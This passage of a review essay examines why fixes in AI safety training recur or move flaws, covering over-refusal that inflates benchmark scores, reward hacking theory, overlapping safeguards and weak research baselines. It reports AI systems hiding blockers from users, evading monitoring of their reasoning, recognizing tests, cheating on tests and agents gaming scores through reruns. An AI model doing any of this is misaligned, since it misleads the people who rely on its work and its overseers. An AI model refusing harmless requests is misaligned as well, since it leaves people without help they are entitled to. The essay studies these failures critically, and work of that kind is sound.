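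The experiments with a single benchmark are the most informative about moved flaws. One team of agents tried to improve results on only one test of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but on two other tests of the same failure, it widened the gap by 12% and closed only 2% of it, respectively. Three more teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't used was close to zero.

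Refusing more was also the easiest way to raise these scores. On the HarmBench benchmark, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. One rejected method left a model answering only 6% of harmless requests. As in the smaller example of models A and C, the benchmark could not separate better judgment from a lower threshold for refusing.

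In two more runs, agents worked on ten safety problems together, using much larger models and a Petri audit as the score. The table compares two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model from one of these runs. Higher is better in every row except the last.

| | Best accepted version | Highest-scoring version, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 21.6 | 48.0 |
| Gap closed, sycophancy or delusion | 17% | 65% |
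| Gap closed, self-harm | 13% | 58% |
| Gap closed, harassment or hate | 33% | 88% |
| Gap closed, child safety | 38% | 31% |
| Over-refusal rating (1 is best) | 1.05 | 1.87 |

Fixing one safety problem rarely made another significantly worse. The trade-off was between fixing the ten problems as a group and keeping the model willing to help. Of the 73 versions rejected in this run, 69 failed the over-refusal check. The accepted version passed that check by the smallest possible margin, as expected when a search pushes against a limit, so it probably refuses slightly more than the original model.

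A weaker check probably missed a side effect in the main experiments. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. None failed the check, because with 200 test prompts it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and the results independent, the probability of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The results aren't fully independent, since the methods share test prompts and some share a starting model, but the pattern still suggests a real loss.

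The researchers' monitors also flagged 39 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, which is the automated version of choosing a checkpoint on test data. No flagged method became a reported result.

More optimization did not always improve safety. For deception, a method near the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the Petri audit as the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they leave open whether more optimization brings more safety. They also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, when a flaw could return.

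### OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2

Developers can reduce the risk of mistaking a moved flaw for a removed one by publishing what got worse alongside what got better. OpenAI did this when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "Blocker Deception", apparently OpenAI's name for this omission.

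A single average over all the tests would have hidden the change. The change matters because a user who doesn't know a file was missing may rely on work the model never properly did. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This helps Codex users but doesn't show that the underlying tendency is gone.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes other regressions in the system card. OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks fall and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. The models may now be better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may just refuse more readily. We can only tell which by comparing refusal rates for similar harmless requests before and after the change. Astra also evaded monitoring of its written reasoning more successfully in some tests, and it showed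 more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated.

A model's ability to recognize tests could undermine every other evaluation result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks it takes to be real and 1% of tasks it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 20% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 8.2%. If a later version recognizes 80% of them and is otherwise identical, they will measure 2.8%. The measured rate will have fallen by about two-thirds, but the model will misbehave just as often with users.

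Mowshowitz argues that steady scores mean developers are falling behind, because tests grow more misleading over time and models face harder challenges. This is plausible, but how far behind depends on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test, and signs of awareness alone don't establish that. Reporting the increase in those signs at least gives readers a reason to discount the favorable results somewhat.

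### Reporting practices and their costs

Most of the earlier failures would probably have come to light sooner if developers had routinely reported one or two more measurements.

| Earlier case | Practice | What it would have shown | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization with DPO | Judge new responses at several points in training | Quality falling while the loss improved | Generating and judging responses |
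| Wrong KL gradients | Check the code on an example small enough to solve by hand | A penalty with no effect, or the wrong sign | A little staff time |
| AI judges that policies fooled | Read a sample of the highest-scoring responses | Refusals that cite invented policies | Skilled readers |
| Over-refusal | Report refusals of matched harmful and harmless prompts | A lower threshold for refusing | Writing and labeling prompts |
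| GPT-4o's flattery | Test for sycophancy with a measure unlike the reward | Agreement with users at the expense of accuracy | A slower release |
| Resistance to correction | Test responses to valid corrections as well as pressure | A model that ignores evidence | More test conversations |
| TRADES | Tune and stop every method by the same rule | Little or no advantage over PGD training | Retraining older methods |
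| Collapse of one-step training | Run a stronger attack on a few training images | Robust accuracy of zero | Very little |

The cheapest practices catch errors in code and attacks that miss their target, and there is little excuse for skipping them.

Detecting a change in rare behavior takes much larger tests. A developer needs about 2,300 harmful prompts for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 1% to 2% at the usual level of statistical significance. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, so a change of this size would usually go unnoticed. Halving the smallest detectable drop takes about four times as many prompts. Chen and colleagues, who ran their instruction-following check on every method, would have needed roughly 800 prompts instead of 200 to detect a drop of about 6 points.

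Measuring whole trade-off curves multiplies the cost again, since each setting of $\beta$ or mixture of safety data can require a separate training run. This is probably too expensive to do in full for the largest models. A reasonable compromise is to trace the curve on a smaller model and test the large one at two or three settings, although the large model's curve may differ.

Human reading is slow, but it can find problems that nobody thought to measure, such as the trick in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Warnings like those from OpenAI's GPT-4o testers help only if developers are willing to delay a release because of an impression they can't back with measurements, and some of those delays will turn out to be unnecessary.

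Developers also have to choose between public and hidden tests. Chen and colleagues' results are believable largely because their benchmarks are hidden, while Schwinn and colleagues want open tests that anyone can repeat. A public test gradually loses its value as developers train toward it, but outsiders can't check the results of a hidden one. Publishing each hidden test when its replacement is ready would let outsiders check its results. However, changing tests would make it hard to compare scores from different years, and evaluators need that comparison to see whether an old flaw has come back.

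## Why the cycles recur, and whether they amount to progress

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why these flaws recur: training optimizes an imperfect measure, some goals conflict, different methods fail under the same conditions, and researchers get more credit for new methods than for checking old ones. Several can apply to the same case, but each fits some cases much better than others.

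### Imperfect proxies

The most general explanation is Goodhart's law. Every method rewards a stand-in for what people want, so enough optimization will find the difference between the two. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is immune to this. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

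$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the average total reward that a policy earns. Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If the available policies include no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, this proxy is unhackable because, at worst, the robot raises its score by swapping the kitchen for a room worth just as much. But if the owner rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner loses a point.

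Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else, so it averages 0.5 points on both the proxy and the true reward. Policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, so it averages 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward. The proxy ranks A higher, although B is far better for the owner.

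Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their result covers any set of policies that contains some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its probabilities. If the true reward distinguishes between policies at all, the only unhackable proxies on that set are those that rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all the same. The result still holds when only policies that do well on the proxy are considered.

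A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal reward lie on the same flat surface, and the surfaces for different rewards are parallel. If the proxy's surfaces are tilted even slightly relative to the true reward's, some change in how often the policy takes each action raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

The result is more hopeful for a finite list of policies, where a proxy that is neither useless nor a perfect copy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this second theorem needs another condition to rule out an unusual case where all the policies lie on a single line. The paper also finds a similar problem for agents that plan using an imperfect model of their environment, except that a finite list of policies does not guarantee a safe option for them.

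It's unclear how far these theorems apply to language models. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Language models fit these assumptions reasonably well if we treat a prompt as the situation and a response of limited length as the action. But a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so training can't make every small change to the responses' probabilities independently. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the policies that training can reach.

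Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition is strict, arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only fault is to undervalue some excellent behavior that training would never find. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, in which hacking occurs only if the policy that is best for the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. It also proves that a proxy repaired with its method isn't hackable in this sense. Doing no worse than the starting model is a weak requirement, but the policy whose math accuracy collapsed under an AI judge would not have met it.

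Robust overfitting counts against the idea that proxies explain every cycle. The networks lost robustness on new images under the same kind of attack they had trained on, so the problem was poor generalization, not a poor choice of measure. The proxy explanation is also a little too easy to apply, because after almost any failure someone can name something the reward left out. It is more informative when it comes with a prediction, such as how far a policy can drift before quality falls.

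### Conflicting goals

If two goals conflict, a fix may only trade one error for another. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods for teaching a model new skills without causing misbehavior elsewhere, using a limited amount of alignment data. They found a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment. Mixing the alignment data into the training set was not enough, and a simple KL penalty on that data did better than more sophisticated methods. They don't treat the trade-off as fixed, and they call for better methods to reduce it.

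Some conflicts are hard to avoid. A model given only the question about igniting fireworks can't help the display technician and also refuse the bomb-maker, and a more capable model couldn't either without more information about the user.

Other conflicts come from a model's limited ability to tell two cases apart. In Lee's steering experiment, for example, the model gained little because it couldn't reliably distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Resisting pressure and accepting correction are compatible in this case, so the trade-off between them should shrink as models get better at judging their own answers.

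A fix that improved both goals at every setting would count against this explanation for that flaw. The explanation also fits overcorrection much better than it fits the return of an old flaw. When DPO's summaries got worse late in training, the training loss improved, but nobody values a low loss for its own sake, so the drop in quality didn't bring another benefit that people wanted.

### Shared conditions for failure

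Developers usually combine several safeguards in the hope that one will work when another fails, an approach called defense in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that how well this works depends on whether the safeguards fail under different conditions. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together about once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they always fail at the same time.

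Even a small overlap in failures greatly raises the risk. Suppose some shared condition disables all ten safeguards in 1% of cases, and they fail independently otherwise. The chance of total failure is then about 1%, 100 million times higher than with full independence. Making each safeguard more reliable in ordinary cases would barely reduce that 1% chance.

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment strategies and seven conditions that might defeat them. The table shows their judgments about five of each. In RLAIF, an AI system replaces the human raters, as in Constitutional AI. Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.

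| Strategy | Deception emerges early in training | AI systems collude | Narrow bad training spreads | Judging is no easier than doing | Good behavior doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | May fail | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| RLAIF | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Weak-to-strong | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Debate | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |
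| Representation engineering | May fail | Holds | Probably holds | Holds | May fail |

The three strategies at the top of the table are the easiest to adopt, and they share most of their weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this to a shared pipeline of pretraining, fine-tuning and feedback, and to the shared assumption that judging a response is easier than producing it. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because the only weakness they share in the table is that good behavior may fail to carry over to new situations. The two strategies not shown avoid more of the failure conditions, but they reduce performance much more or require much more human labor.

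This explanation fits several of the cycles well. DPO replaced the reward model but learned from the same comparisons, so it picked up the same bias toward long answers. The small judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment had copied the gold judge's reasoning, and the same invented policies fooled both.

But Dung and Mai reasoned about which strategies would fail together and did not measure it. They call their analysis exploratory, and it focuses more on catastrophic failures than on faults such as flattery. A direct test would be fairly simple. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks should get past both. A measured rate of 8% would show that they share most of their weaknesses, while rates close to 1% across many pairs of safeguards would be strong evidence against the explanation.

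### Research incentives

The remaining explanation is about researchers more than models. A new method with a higher score is easier to publish than a careful check of an old one, so fixes that never worked well can pass for successes. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for independent checks in ten alignment papers. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations.

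This is weak evidence by itself. One person classified the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true rate could be as high as 28%. A new paper can hardly cite a replication either, because nobody else has had time to do one. Outside audits are possible before publication, so their absence is stronger evidence.

Audits in other parts of machine learning give better evidence of what happens when nobody checks. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending items such as products and films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. Properly tuned simple methods, some based on decades-old ideas, often beat six of those seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not beat a well-tuned linear model on every measure.

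In one of these comparisons, simply recommending the most popular items to everyone beat the neural method. The top five suggestions included the right item 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. Another neural method won by a wide margin on the test data its developers had shared, but the items in it didn't look like a random sample. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues drew new random samples, the method did slightly worse than recommending popular items.

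They call the result "phantom progress" and blame weak baselines above all. Once a neural method became accepted as the state of the art, researchers compared new methods with it and not with older methods that were just as good. They also complain that researchers pursued only higher accuracy, with no hypothesis to guide them. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), an extended audit, similarly found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

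*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found a similar pattern in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Many papers had reported more than doubling the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues retrained 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same network and tuning procedure. The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbor belonged to the same class.

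| Images | Before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products for sale | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Results on cars and products improved somewhat but did not come close to doubling. Many of the earlier papers had compared a new method on a stronger network with an old one on a weaker network. Most had also used test images to choose when to stop training. Some of the low scores for the contrastive loss seem to have come from a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs. Later papers kept citing those scores without rerunning the method.

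Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) did a similar audit of preference training in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They gave DPO and seven alternatives the same starting point and tuned each one over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. Many of the reported advantages disappeared, and every alternative did about as well as DPO or worse. The choice that mattered most was whether a method compares the two responses in a pair or scores each separately, which few papers had discussed. Two of the methods were designed to save a step by merging supervised fine-tuning with preference training, but they worked better with a separate fine-tuning step.

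These audits show that weak comparisons are common, but they don't show that incentives cause them. Someone who copies an old baseline score may just be saving time. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues did notice that researchers were sharing their core code more often, probably because conferences had begun to consider reproducibility, which suggests that incentives matter. If fields that reward replication had just as many false successes, the incentive explanation would be much less plausible.

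The explanation also accounts poorly for fixes that worked and then failed, and alignment research contains an exception to it. Rafailov was the lead author of both the original DPO paper and the 2024 study that documented DPO's overoptimization. Finding a serious flaw in a popular method can help a researcher's career, even if that researcher helped create the method.

### Whack-a-mole or ordinary engineering

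Critics often compare this record to whack-a-mole, arguing that developers suppress each symptom and leave the cause in place. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry post about the company's alignment training, counts "at least three completely distinct, high-profile screw-ups", beginning with GPT-4o's flattery. The word "distinct" partly undercuts the complaint, because three different failures, though bad, aren't the same as one failure that nobody could fix.

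Results that change with the setting are better evidence for the critics. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* reviews work on "fake alignment", in which a model handles a question safely in one format, such as multiple choice, but not in another. After safety training, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent. Training against visible signs of misconduct may also teach a model to hide it, which would make a failed repair look successful.

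Others think repeated repair is how engineering works. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, argues that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". In the same article, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike lists early reasoning models that cheated on tests or lied a lot, but concludes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

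The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, yet he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". Leike told Transformer that the field is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is more critical of today's models in his post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. But one lab employee who pushed back in the comments didn't dispute any of his particular claims and objected only to what they thought the post had left out.

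The main disagreement is about whether repair will keep working. Garriga-Alonso thinks it will, because he expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage. New models need a great deal of capital, improve slowly during training, and have so far improved smoothly from one to the next. A sudden jump in ability, or a failure that nobody could reverse, would count heavily against his view.

Greenblatt expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. He also grants that basic methods for using AI systems to oversee stronger ones have worked better than he expected. Presumably, he and Hubinger would become more optimistic if those methods kept working on models whose output people can't check directly. That is hard to test in advance, because researchers can imitate the situation by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, but people still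 understand both models fairly well.

Critics who say a repair only suppresses a symptom should accept evidence that is easier to collect. Their criticism becomes hard to maintain if the repair works in settings that training never covered and still works after further training on other tasks. Few repairs have been tested in both ways.

A long record of successful repairs would not satisfy some critics, since the failure they fear might happen only once. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues, in reply to the engineering analogy, that a mistake with a steam engine breaks the machine or, at worst, kills the driver, while a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone. In December 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk levels people accept elsewhere.

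This is also why some optimists find the pessimistic case frustrating. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) question the evidence behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An argument is very hard to test if no failure short of catastrophe could confirm it and no success could weaken it. This doesn't make it false, but people who hold it would help their side by naming observations that would lower their estimate of the risk.

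There is some support for optimists' further claim that failures are getting milder or easier to find. Overoptimization shrank in each round of iterated RLHF, and OpenAI noticed and reversed GPT-4o's flattery within days, whereas researchers took about a year to document DPO's overoptimization. But the speed of discovery is a misleading measure. Suppose half of all flaws take three months to find and half take three years. Among fixes introduced in the past year, every flaw found so far will have taken less than a year to find, so discovery will seem to have become faster even if nothing has changed. A fair comparison would follow every fix for the same length of time and include those with no known flaw.

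### Repairs that predict and repairs that only absorb

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos dealt with a similar problem around 1970. Scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one failed prediction, and usually adjust a secondary assumption while keeping the core. Lakatos thought this was reasonable as long as the adjustments also led to new predictions, some of which came true. He called a research programme progressive if its adjustments did this, and degenerating if they only accommodated known failures. One of his examples of a progressive programme was Newtonian physics, which predicted the return of Halley's comet decades in advance.

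Lakatos was judging long series of theories, so applying his test to a single repair stretches it somewhat. It is still useful to ask whether the diagnosis behind a repair predicted anything besides the failure that prompted it. Two repairs to DPO differ in this respect.

The first is Razin and colleagues' repair for refusal training that had made models refuse less. They blamed pairs of responses that the model represents too similarly. This diagnosis predicted which groups of pairs would do the most harm and, more surprisingly, that a developer could get more refusals by throwing away most of the refusal data. Both predictions came true, so the repair was progressive by Lakatos's standard.

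The length penalty for DPO did less well. It helped with the problem it was designed for, but quality still fell late in training. If length had been the underlying cause of overoptimization, the penalty should have stopped that decline too.

A repair can be useful without passing this test. Automated researchers at Anthropic found training methods by searching for higher scores, and many of those methods also worked on hidden benchmarks and larger models. But the search didn't require a theory of why a method worked, so it gives developers little basis for predicting where the method will stop working. A tested diagnosis gives them a better basis for such predictions. For example, Razin and colleagues' work lets a developer check how similar the pairs are before training on a model and a dataset that nobody has tried.

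The many alternatives to DPO look worse by this test. Most came with an argument for why they should work better, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the expected advantage often vanished with equal tuning. Musgrave and colleagues made the same point about metric learning, arguing that if a method's gains don't exist, the explanation for them must be wrong too. These results are a reason to ask the designers of each new method what they expect to happen in a case they haven't yet tested. They aren't a reason to give up on preference training, since Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme can recover.
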